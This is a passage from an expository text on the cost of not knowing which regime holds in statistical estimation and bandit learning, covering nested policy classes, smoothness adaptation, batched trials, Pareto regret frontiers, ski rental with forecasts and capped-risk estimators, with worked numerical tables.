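3. Use the random rounds to estimate how much a longer list would lower the loss.
4. If the improvement is clearly above zero, move to the shortest list that shows it.

The test in step 3 takes few random rounds. Learning d weights takes a number of rounds proportional to d, but estimating how much they would help takes only about √d. For 10,000 weights, that is 100 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The reason is similar to the one for the James–Stein estimator. Each weight may be impossible to estimate, but she needs only one number that combines them all.

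The table compares two versions of the method with the oracle for a million rounds, again without constants.

| Features that matter (d) | Oracle, √(dT) | First version, T^(2/3) × d^(1/3) | Second version, T^(3/4) + √(dT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 21,500 | 34,800 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 100,000 | 63,200 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 215,000 | 132,000 |

The second version matches the oracle's order once d is at least √T, which is 1,000 here. Neither bound depends on the length of the longest list, but both require the features to vary in every direction when she chooses at random, and they get worse as the variation in the least variable direction shrinks.

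### The general question and its answer

In 2020, Foster and colleagues posed the open problem of whether something similar holds for any nested classes. They offered $300 for a method with regret of order T^α × (log Nₘ)^(1−α) for every class m, for some α at least 1/2 and less than 1, or for a proof that none exists. The two exponents must sum to 1 so that the learner can learn any class that the oracle could. Regret of √T × log Nₘ is easy to get, but if log Nₘ is 1,000, that bound is a million over a million rounds, which guarantees nothing. The oracle's regret would be about 32,000.

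Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that no such method exists, even when losses are random. Their proof uses a problem with three options. The small class has one policy, which always picks option 3. The large class adds k policies. The context consists of k coin tosses, one for each added policy, and each of these policies picks option 1 or 2 according to its own toss. Either all the added policies have an average loss of 0.5, or one of them has an average loss of only 0.5 − Δ/2. Option 3 always has a loss of 0.5 − Δ/4, halfway between those two values.

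The losses of options 1 and 2 add up to 1, so trying either one shows what every added policy would have lost, while trying option 3 shows nothing. The argument has four steps, given here without constants.

1. Suppose no added policy is good. Each try of option 1 or 2 then adds about Δ to her regret. If she guarantees regret of at most C√T in this case, she can afford about C√T/Δ tries.
2. To find out whether one of the k policies is good, she needs about (log k)/Δ² tries.
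3. If Δ is slightly below (log k)/(C√T), she can't afford enough tries, so she often stays with option 3 to the end.
4. If one of the policies was good after all, she has lost about Δ in every round, which adds up to (log k)/C × √T.

Step 2 is the main new result. With general policies, finding out whether any policy is good takes about as many tries as finding out which one is, so the test that needs few tries for linear models doesn't carry over.

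The learner can choose C. For log k = 100 and a million rounds, the table gives the best possible orders of regret.

| Choice of C | Small class is enough | Large class is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Oracle | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With C = 10 she does no better than if she had ignored the small class. With any other choice she does worse than the oracle in at least one column. Marinov and Zimmert also give a method that reaches any chosen row, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound for the whole table with random losses applies to learners who choose which policy to follow before looking at the context. A separate theorem, which rules out the guarantee asked for in the open problem, applies to every learner.

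The same trade-off, with S in place of log k, applies to a learner who wants to keep up with a best option that changes S times. Without knowing S, she can't achieve regret of order √(SKT) for every S if an adversary times the changes in response to her choices, but she can if the losses are random between changes and the timing of the changes doesn't depend on her choices.

The result also answered a question about full feedback that Yoav Freund asked in 2016. He asked whether a method could have regret of order √(V log(1/q)) against the best fraction q of the options, for every q at once. Here V is the sum over rounds of the variance of the losses across options, weighted by the learner's probabilities. No such method exists, because a learner could run it on reweighted bandit losses and do better than the table above allows. In *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, Freund, Harvey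 and colleagues (2026) prove nearly this bound, but they weight the variance differently and need V to exceed the logarithm of the number of options. Marinov and Zimmert's argument doesn't cover that case.

### When the loss shrinks with time

A learner may still do nearly as well as the oracle on a particular problem if the run is long enough. *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles* (Krishnamurthy and Athey, 2021) gives an algorithm that fits models from all the classes to the data so far and explores at the rate that suits the simplest class it hasn't yet ruled out. It rules out a class when that class predicts held-out losses clearly worse than the full set of classes does. If some class contains the true average losses, the algorithm's regret over T rounds with K options is of order d² + √(KdT), where d measures the complexity of the smallest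 such class. For d = 10, two options and a million rounds, the two terms are 100 and about 4,500, so the first adds little.

This is compatible with the impossibility result because the d² leaves out a factor that depends on how badly the smaller classes fit. In the problem with three options, a learner whose regret stays near √t when the small class is enough can make about √t/Δ informative tries in t rounds. She needs (log k)/Δ² of them to notice the better policy, which takes about (log k)²/Δ² rounds. For log k = 100, that is 160,000 rounds if Δ is 0.25 and a million if Δ is 0.1. A run of ten million rounds would be long enough for Δ = 0.1 but not for Δ = 0.03, which needs about 11 million. As with Hodges' estimator, the loss disappears for each fixed problem but not uniformly over all problems.

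Krishnamurthy and Athey also show that the d² term shrinks to order d, and no longer affects the rate, if the learner can detect a wrong class however she chooses her options. The three-option problem violates this condition, because a learner who always picks option 3 sees nothing that contradicts the small class.

### Every dimension at once

Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits*, prove a similar limit for linear models. The learner has a fixed set of options, each with a list of features, and only the first d features affect the reward. If the learner's regret over T rounds is at most B on problems of low dimension, it must be at least of order dT/B on some problem of higher dimension d, provided B is at least d. With B = 1,000, d = 100 and T = 1,000,000, this lower bound is of order 100,000, while an oracle that knows d has regret of order 10,000.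 No method can therefore have regret of order √(dT) for every d at once.

The test that needs few trials doesn't help here, because its guarantee gets worse as the number of options grows. Zhu and Nowak allow a very large number of options, and count a method as good only if its regret depends on that number at most through logarithms. If, for example, each option has its own feature, the learner learns nothing about the others by trying one. The linear model is then an ordinary bandit with d options, and Lattimore's trade-off applies.

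### A linear model that is slightly wrong

Not knowing how wrong a model is turns out to be much less of a problem. Suppose a linear model with d features predicts every option's average loss to within ε, but the learner doesn't know ε. The method in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* has regret of order

d√T + ε√d × T,

apart from a logarithmic factor. This is the best possible order even for an oracle that knows ε. For d = 10, a million rounds and ε = 0.01, the first term is 10,000 and the second about 32,000. With ε = 0.001, the second term falls to about 3,200. The two are equal when ε is √(d/T), or about 0.003.

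The method runs 13 copies of a bandit algorithm, each tuned for a different ε, with each ε about a third of the one before. In each round, a master algorithm, itself a bandit method, chooses which copy to follow, and only that copy learns. Earlier work had used the same scheme, called corralling, to combine arbitrary bandit algorithms.

This method's weakness is that a copy the master rarely follows learns slowly and so looks worse than it is. Suppose the master follows the right copy only one time in a hundred. That copy then has 10,000 rounds to learn from instead of a million. Its regret from learning is 10 × √10,000 = 1,000, or 0.1 per round, compared with 0.01 per round if the master had always followed it. At this rate, the regret over a million rounds would be 100,000 instead of 10,000.

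The master can correct for this by giving a credit to a copy it rarely follows, but setting the credit requires the size of the regret from learning, and a single size has to work for every copy. This is possible when ε is the only unknown, because the regret from learning, d√T, doesn't depend on ε. The rest of the regret, ε√d per round, grows with ε, but it stays at about 0.032 per round however rarely the master follows the copy, so it needs no credit.

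When the right class is unknown, the regret from learning, √(KT log Nₘ), differs from class to class. A credit that suits the small class is too small for the large one, and a larger credit makes the master use the large class for too many rounds when the small one would do. Choosing the size of the credit amounts to choosing C in the table above, and Marinov and Zimmert's method moves from row to row by changing it.

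### Options on a continuum

The options may also form a continuum, such as every price between 0 and 1 dollar. If similar prices earn similar rewards, the learner can divide the range into cells and treat each cell as one option. Suppose an option at distance x from the best one is worse by at most x^s, where s is the smoothness of the reward near its peak. For s = 1 and a million rounds, an oracle that knows s uses about 100 cells. The coarseness of the cells adds up to 0.01 to the regret each round, or 10,000 in total, and learning which cell is best adds about √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000. In general, the oracle's regret is of order T^((s+1)/(2s+1)) over T rounds.

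*Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* (Locatelli and Carpentier, 2018) proves that no method can match this for every s. To see why, suppose a method's regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds when the reward is smooth, with one broad peak.

1. Let the broad peak be 0.032 higher than everything else. Each try elsewhere costs 0.032, so the method can make only about 32,000 such tries.
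2. Divide the rest of the range into 32 cells. At least one of them gets no more than about 1,000 tries.
3. Add a narrow peak in that cell, 0.032 higher than the broad one. If s is 1, a peak as narrow as one cell can be about that high. Detecting it takes about 1/0.032² = 1,000 tries, so the method may well miss it.
4. Missing it costs 0.032 per round, or 32,000 in total. An oracle that knew s was 1 would have regret of order 10,000.

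Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, works out all the best possible compromises. The learner picks a number m between 1/2 and 1, and her regret is of order T raised to the larger of m and 1 − ms/(s+1). The table gives three choices of m for a million rounds.

| Smoothness s | Oracle | m = 1/2 | m = 3/5 | m = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 31,600 | 100,000 | 63,100 | 46,400 |
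| 1 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 15,800 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| very large | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Each choice matches the oracle at only one value of s. At other values, the ratio grows as a power of T, whereas the factor for estimating a curve at a point is logarithmic.

Hadiji's method reaches any of these compromises by working from fine cells to coarse ones, instead of the usual reverse. It starts with a short phase and many cells, then repeatedly doubles the phase length and halves the number of cells. Each phase also includes one extra option for every earlier phase, which is to repeat a random choice from that phase, so that the coarse cells don't lose a narrow peak. On average, this option does as well as the earlier phase did. The proven bound is very loose. For m = 1/2 and a million rounds, it is about 13,000 times the figures in the table, which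 is too loose to give any guarantee at that length.

Knowing more about the reward can remove the obstacle. If the learner knows the height of the best peak, she can tell that she is below it without searching everywhere, and Locatelli and Carpentier show that methods with suitable extra information can match the oracle. Foster and colleagues likewise point out that knowing the lowest possible loss would let her test each model class by running an algorithm for it. The obstacle also disappears, up to logarithmic factors, if only the final choice matters, because rewards lost while exploring then don't count.

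### Learning in batches

Not knowing the smoothness also limits adaptation in contextual problems with only two options. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives a case in which the oracle's regret is of order T^(1/3), which is 100 when T is a million rounds. A method that is optimal when the rewards have smoothness 2 must have regret of order at least T^(2/5), or about 250, on some of the rougher problems.

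In that setting, not knowing the margin has no such effect if the learner sees each result before the next round. The margin parameter α describes how often the two options are nearly tied. The chance that their average rewards differ by less than δ, without being equal, is at most proportional to δ^α. An α of 0 imposes no restriction, while an infinite α means that one option is clearly better in every case where they differ. An online method doesn't need to know α because it can compare the options separately for each type of case and stop as soon as the results show that one is clearly worse.

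In a clinical trial or a school programme, results may arrive in only a few batches, and the learner can't stop partway through a batch. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, measure the resulting loss by the cost of adaptation, using regret in place of risk and treating each value of α as a regime. They prove that this cost grows like a power of T for any fixed number of batches.

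Suppose T = 1,000,000 patients arrive in two batches, each patient is described by one number, and the average rewards change at a bounded rate with that number. The learner must fix the size of the first batch before seeing any results. By Jiang and Ma's formulas, the best size is T^0.24, or about 28 patients. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Margin | Oracle's first batch | Oracle's regret | Regret with a first batch of 28 | Ratio |
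|---|---|---|---|---|
| α infinite | about 1 | about 1 | 28 | 28 |
| α = 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 110,000 | 28 |
| α = 0 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 331,000 | 10 |

A larger first batch would help in the last two rows but waste more patients in the first row, where a handful is enough to see which treatment is better. Adding batches lowers the ratio quickly, because she can start small and decide later how much more to explore. Solving the same equations gives a ratio of about 4 for three batches and about 2 for four.

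It takes on the order of log log T batches to remove the power of T from the ratio and leave only logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, that is 2.6 batches for a million patients and 3.3 for a trillion. With fewer batches than that order, the ratio grows faster than any power of log T. Jiang and Ma's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of (log T)² and a high power of the number of batches, so the ratios of 4 and 2 are rough guides to what a trial would lose.

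## Deciding how to divide the cost between regimes

When no method can match the oracle in every regime, the designer has to decide in which regimes the method will do worse than the oracle. In the two-batch trial, for example, a first batch of 28 patients was a compromise between the three margins, but a hospital that expected many near ties might prefer a first batch of thousands.

With the two instruments, the researcher has four main choices. She can assume that b = 0 and use the 0.2/0.8 average, use the safe reading, or use soft thresholding to keep the largest ratio of her risk to the oracle's small. She can also favour one regime and limit the harm in the others.

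Committing is better whenever b is smaller than 1.12, the standard deviation of the gap between the readings. Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, shows that the same limit applies to any standard model that leaves out one parameter. In large samples, the simpler model gives better estimates as long as the missing parameter is within one standard error of the value the simpler model assumes. Hjort also points out that committing suits someone who is certain that b = 0, while the safe reading suits someone who considers every value of b equally likely. Most researchers' beliefs fall between these extremes.

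### Following a belief, with a cap on the harm

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between relying on a belief and guarding against the worst case. The researcher caps the worst-case risk somewhat above the minimax risk. Among the methods within the cap, she picks the one with the lowest average risk under a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what earlier experience suggests. They called the result a restricted Bayes solution.

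Suppose she believes b follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without a cap, her best estimate of b is 0.44 times the gap, and her average risk under this belief is 0.56. But if b is actually 5, her risk is 5.3. To keep the worst-case risk at 1.2, she can use the same estimate but never let it differ from the gap by more than 0.56. Her estimate is then still 0.44 times the gap for gaps up to about 1 in size, and for larger gaps it is 0.56 closer to zero than the gap. Her average risk rises to 0.69. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris studied rules of this kind in 1971, which are simpler than the exact restricted Bayes solution and serve the same purpose.

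Bickel (1984), in *Parametric Robustness*, applied the idea to two nested models. The researcher thinks the small model is adequate, so she minimises her risk under it while capping her risk under the large one. According to *Introduction to Three Papers on Robustness*, this problem has no explicit solution, but soft thresholding gives an approximate one. The table shows what different caps achieve with soft thresholding (second column), where the cap sets the threshold, and with the rule for a normal belief (third column).

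| Cap on worst-case risk | Risk if b = 0 | Average risk if b is normal with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (safe reading) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| none | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Raising the cap on worst-case risk from 1 to 1.1 times the safe reading's cuts the risk at b = 0 by 36 per cent, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 cuts it by only another 10 points. With a cap of 1.1, a researcher gains 0.36 if b = 0 and loses at most 0.1 otherwise, so she gains on average if she gives b = 0 a probability above about 22 per cent. With a cap of 2, that threshold rises to about 59 per cent.

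Armstrong and colleagues cap the worst-case risk of their adaptive estimators in the same way. They still minimise the largest ratio of the estimator's risk to the oracle's, but only among estimators that respect the cap. This is another minimax problem, whose loss divides each squared error by the smaller of the oracle's risk and a fixed number. The computer adjusts that number until the worst-case risk equals the cap.

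They recommend this when the two estimates differ greatly in precision, as in the schooling example. Capping risk at 50 per cent above the safe estimate's lowers the soft threshold from 2.07 to 0.71 standard deviations of the gap. The estimated return to a year of schooling is then 10.2 − 0.71 × 2.39 = 8.5 per cent, rather than the regression's 7.1. The optimal rule with the same cap gives 8.0. The next table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points, calculated from these thresholds and the published standard errors.

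| Method | Error if the regression is unbiased | Largest error at any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| Safe estimate | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Soft thresholding, no cap | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| Soft thresholding, 50 per cent cap | 1.3 | 2.9 |

### Favouring one option when learning by trial

A company trying a new strategy may want especially small regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that with two options, T rounds and bandit feedback, the product of the worst-case regrets against the two options must be at least about T. Over a million rounds, the company can have 1,000 against each, but if it insists on 100 against the existing strategy, it must accept about 10,000 against the new one. Leaving out constants, the reasoning is the same as for nested policy classes. If the new strategy is worse by 0.01, a guarantee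 of 100 allows at most 10,000 tries of it, which is about the number needed to tell it from one that is better by 0.01. The company will therefore often stay with its existing strategy even when the new one is better by 0.01, and its regret will be about 10,000 over the million rounds.

The table gives other points on this frontier. The third column shows the corresponding guarantee if the company saw both results in every round. That bound is of order √(T log(1/w)) for an option with starting weight w, and Lattimore attributes it to 2005 work by Marcus Hutter and Jan Poland. The last column gives the belief for which each row has the lowest average of the two bandit guarantees.

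| Regret if the existing strategy is best | Regret if the new one is best: bandit feedback | Regret if the new one is best: both results seen | Suits a company this sure of its existing strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 50% |
| 300 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 92% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,100 | 99% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 99.99% |

Favouring one option weakens the guarantee for the other slightly when the company sees both results, and much more when it doesn't. By these figures, the guarantees in the third row are preferable to equal guarantees only if the new strategy has less than about a 9 per cent chance of being better.

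With ten new strategies instead of one, guaranteeing regret of at most 100 against the existing strategy forces regret of order 100,000 against at least one of the new ones. The loss is smaller if the best new strategy is only slightly better than the existing one. If it is better by 0.001, staying with the existing strategy loses only 1,000 over the run, and Lattimore's method also limits the loss in this way.

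All these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Taken literally, Lattimore's lower bound implies only that a regret guarantee of 100 against one option requires a guarantee of at least about 150 against the other, and the proven guarantees for his method are 252 times the ideal ones. The theorem shows how quickly one guarantee worsens as the other improves, but a company couldn't use it to predict its actual regret.

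The same product appears when the regimes are sets of assumptions. In *Causal Bandits* (2024), the learner sees an intermediate result after each action, such as a patient's blood pressure. In the benign regime, an action affects the reward only through that result. With 100 actions, four possible intermediate results and a million rounds, an oracle that knew the regime was benign would have regret of order 2,000. The product of the regret guarantees in the benign regime and in general must be at least of order 100 × 1,000,000, so a learner who wants regret of order 2,000 in the benign regime must accept at least order 50,000 in general. A learner who ignores the intermediate result has regret of about 10,000 in both.

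### How far to trust a forecast

In the earlier ski-rental example, the skier paid at most about twice the least possible cost without knowing how long the season would last. Now suppose she has a forecast of its length, which may be wrong. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) describes a rule that Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina proposed in 2018. It has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If renting costs 1 a day and buying costs B, she buys on day λB when the forecast is B days or more, and on day B/λ when it is shorter. Her cost is at most 1 + λ times the least possible if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong.

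Suppose skis cost 100 and λ = 0.5. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys on the morning of day 50, after 49 days of renting. If it is for a short season, she waits until day 200 to buy.

| Forecast | Actual season | She pays | Least possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| under 100 days | 80 days | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
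| under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

With λ = 1 she ignores the forecast, and both limits are 2. With λ = 0.1 they are 1.1 and 11. According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), Wei and Zhang proved in 2020 that no rule with a fixed buying day can improve one of these limits without worsening the other. If she picks the buying day at random from a suitable distribution, her average cost with λ = 0.5 is at most about 1.27 times the least possible when the forecast is right and 2.6 times when it is wrong.

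A forecast that is only slightly wrong does less harm. The same work gives a limit on the ratio that grows with the forecast's error. If the forecast is 110 days and the season lasts 90, she pays 149 instead of 90, a ratio of 1.66, which is below the limit of 1.94 for that error.

She can choose λ according to how likely she thinks the forecast is to be right. If she puts that probability at p and treats the two limits as her actual ratios, her average ratio is lowest when λ = √((1 − p)/p). For example, if she thinks the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, she should set λ to 0.5, which gives an average ratio of at most 1.8. If she thinks it is right no more than half the time, she should ignore it.

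She has to rely on her judgement to set λ if she buys skis only once, but she can learn it from experience if she faces the same choice every winter. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) does this with an algorithm related to Hedge. Over many seasons, the algorithm approaches the guarantee of the best fixed λ while also learning to forecast.

The forecast can also be a whole probability distribution over season lengths. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) fixes a limit on the worst-case ratio, then compares how well policies do if the distribution is right. This is close to Hodges and Lehmann's proposal, with the forecast as the prior. With skis costing 50 and a limit of 1.7, the paper's randomised policy did better than the earlier rule in all its comparisons.

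The trade-off changes if the skier measures the extra cost in money instead of as a ratio. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves that a method whose extra cost is of order √B when the predicted distribution is right, where B is the price of the skis, must have an extra cost of order B log B when the prediction is badly wrong. For skis costing 100, these are about 10 and 460, ignoring constants. Buying on day 100 regardless of the prediction never costs more than 99 extra.

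### Whether to equalise the ratios

Armstrong and colleagues give two reasons for making the largest ratio to the oracle as small as possible. The first is that it may help people with different beliefs to agree. Suppose one camp of researchers is certain that the precise instrument is unbiased, and another thinks that its bias could be anything. Under its own beliefs, the first camp's preferred estimator has a worst-case risk of 0.20, and the second's has a worst-case risk of 1. A chair who wants both camps to accept the same estimator has to compensate each for the increase in its risk. Soft thresholding raises the first camp's risk to 0.37 and the second's to 1.56, increases of 85 and 56 per cent. If compensation depends only on the percentage increase, the chair can reach agreement with the least compensation by choosing the adaptive estimator.

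The argument depends mostly on that last condition. Armstrong and colleagues derive it by assuming that the cost of winning a camp over grows with the logarithm of the risk the camp must accept, and they note that other assumptions lead to other forms of adaptation. If the cost grew in proportion to the risk itself, the relevant increases would be 0.17 and 0.56, and the second camp would need more than three times as much compensation as the first. The chair would then prefer a threshold of about 0.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to the cap of 1.2 in the first table, instead of 0.84. The committee story therefore supports a compromise between camps, but it doesn't show that the compromise should equalise ratios.

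The other reason is ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to rely on probabilities one doesn't know. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that certain axioms about such reluctance lead to minimax decisions. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the ratio as the regret an ambiguity-averse researcher feels for accepting more worst-case risk than necessary. This explains why someone might want a small ratio, but it isn't a reason for someone willing to state probabilities to want one.

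A Bayesian would object that a researcher with a usable prior should use it. The adaptive estimator is optimal under a particular prior, but nobody believes that prior, which was chosen to make the problem hard. Hjort describes the "Bayesian epsilon" approach, which uses a more natural prior. The simple model is exactly right with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the bias follows a normal distribution. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the normal distribution's standard deviation is 3 times that of the gap. If the readings are 10 and 11, the estimate is 10.73, close to the weighted average of 10.8. If they are 10 and 14, the estimate is 10.43, because a gap of 4 is strong evidence of bias. Soft thresholding gives 10.75 in both cases.

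The Bayesian estimate makes better use of the evidence if the prior is roughly right. But if the readings are 10 and 50, this prior still moves the estimate to 13.2, because under it, part of even an enormous gap counts as noise. A cap on worst-case risk would prevent that, and so would a prior that gives more probability to very large biases. Also, published estimates have many readers, who may not accept one researcher's prior.

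The higher the cost of adaptation, the more a prior could add. In the hospital example, the adaptive rule's risk is at most 15 per cent above the oracle's. Knowing the right bound on the bias would therefore lower the researcher's worst-case risk by at most 13 per cent, so the bound is hardly worth arguing about. In the schooling example, the cost is several hundred per cent, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that choosing a bound then involves trade-offs that no method can avoid.

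The schooling example also illustrates the objection that ratios can give great weight to trivial losses. If the regression is unbiased, uncapped soft thresholding has an error of 0.23 percentage points and the oracle 0.03. In squared error the first is about 60 times the second, though few economists would care about the difference. Keeping the ratio that low allows errors of up to 5.5 points when the regression is badly biased, against 2.4 for the safe estimate, and that difference could change a conclusion about whether schooling pays. The 50 per cent cap raises the ratio at zero bias to well over a hundred but reduces the largest error to 2.9 points. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the better trade-off here, and expect the capped estimates to win wider agreement than discarding the regression.
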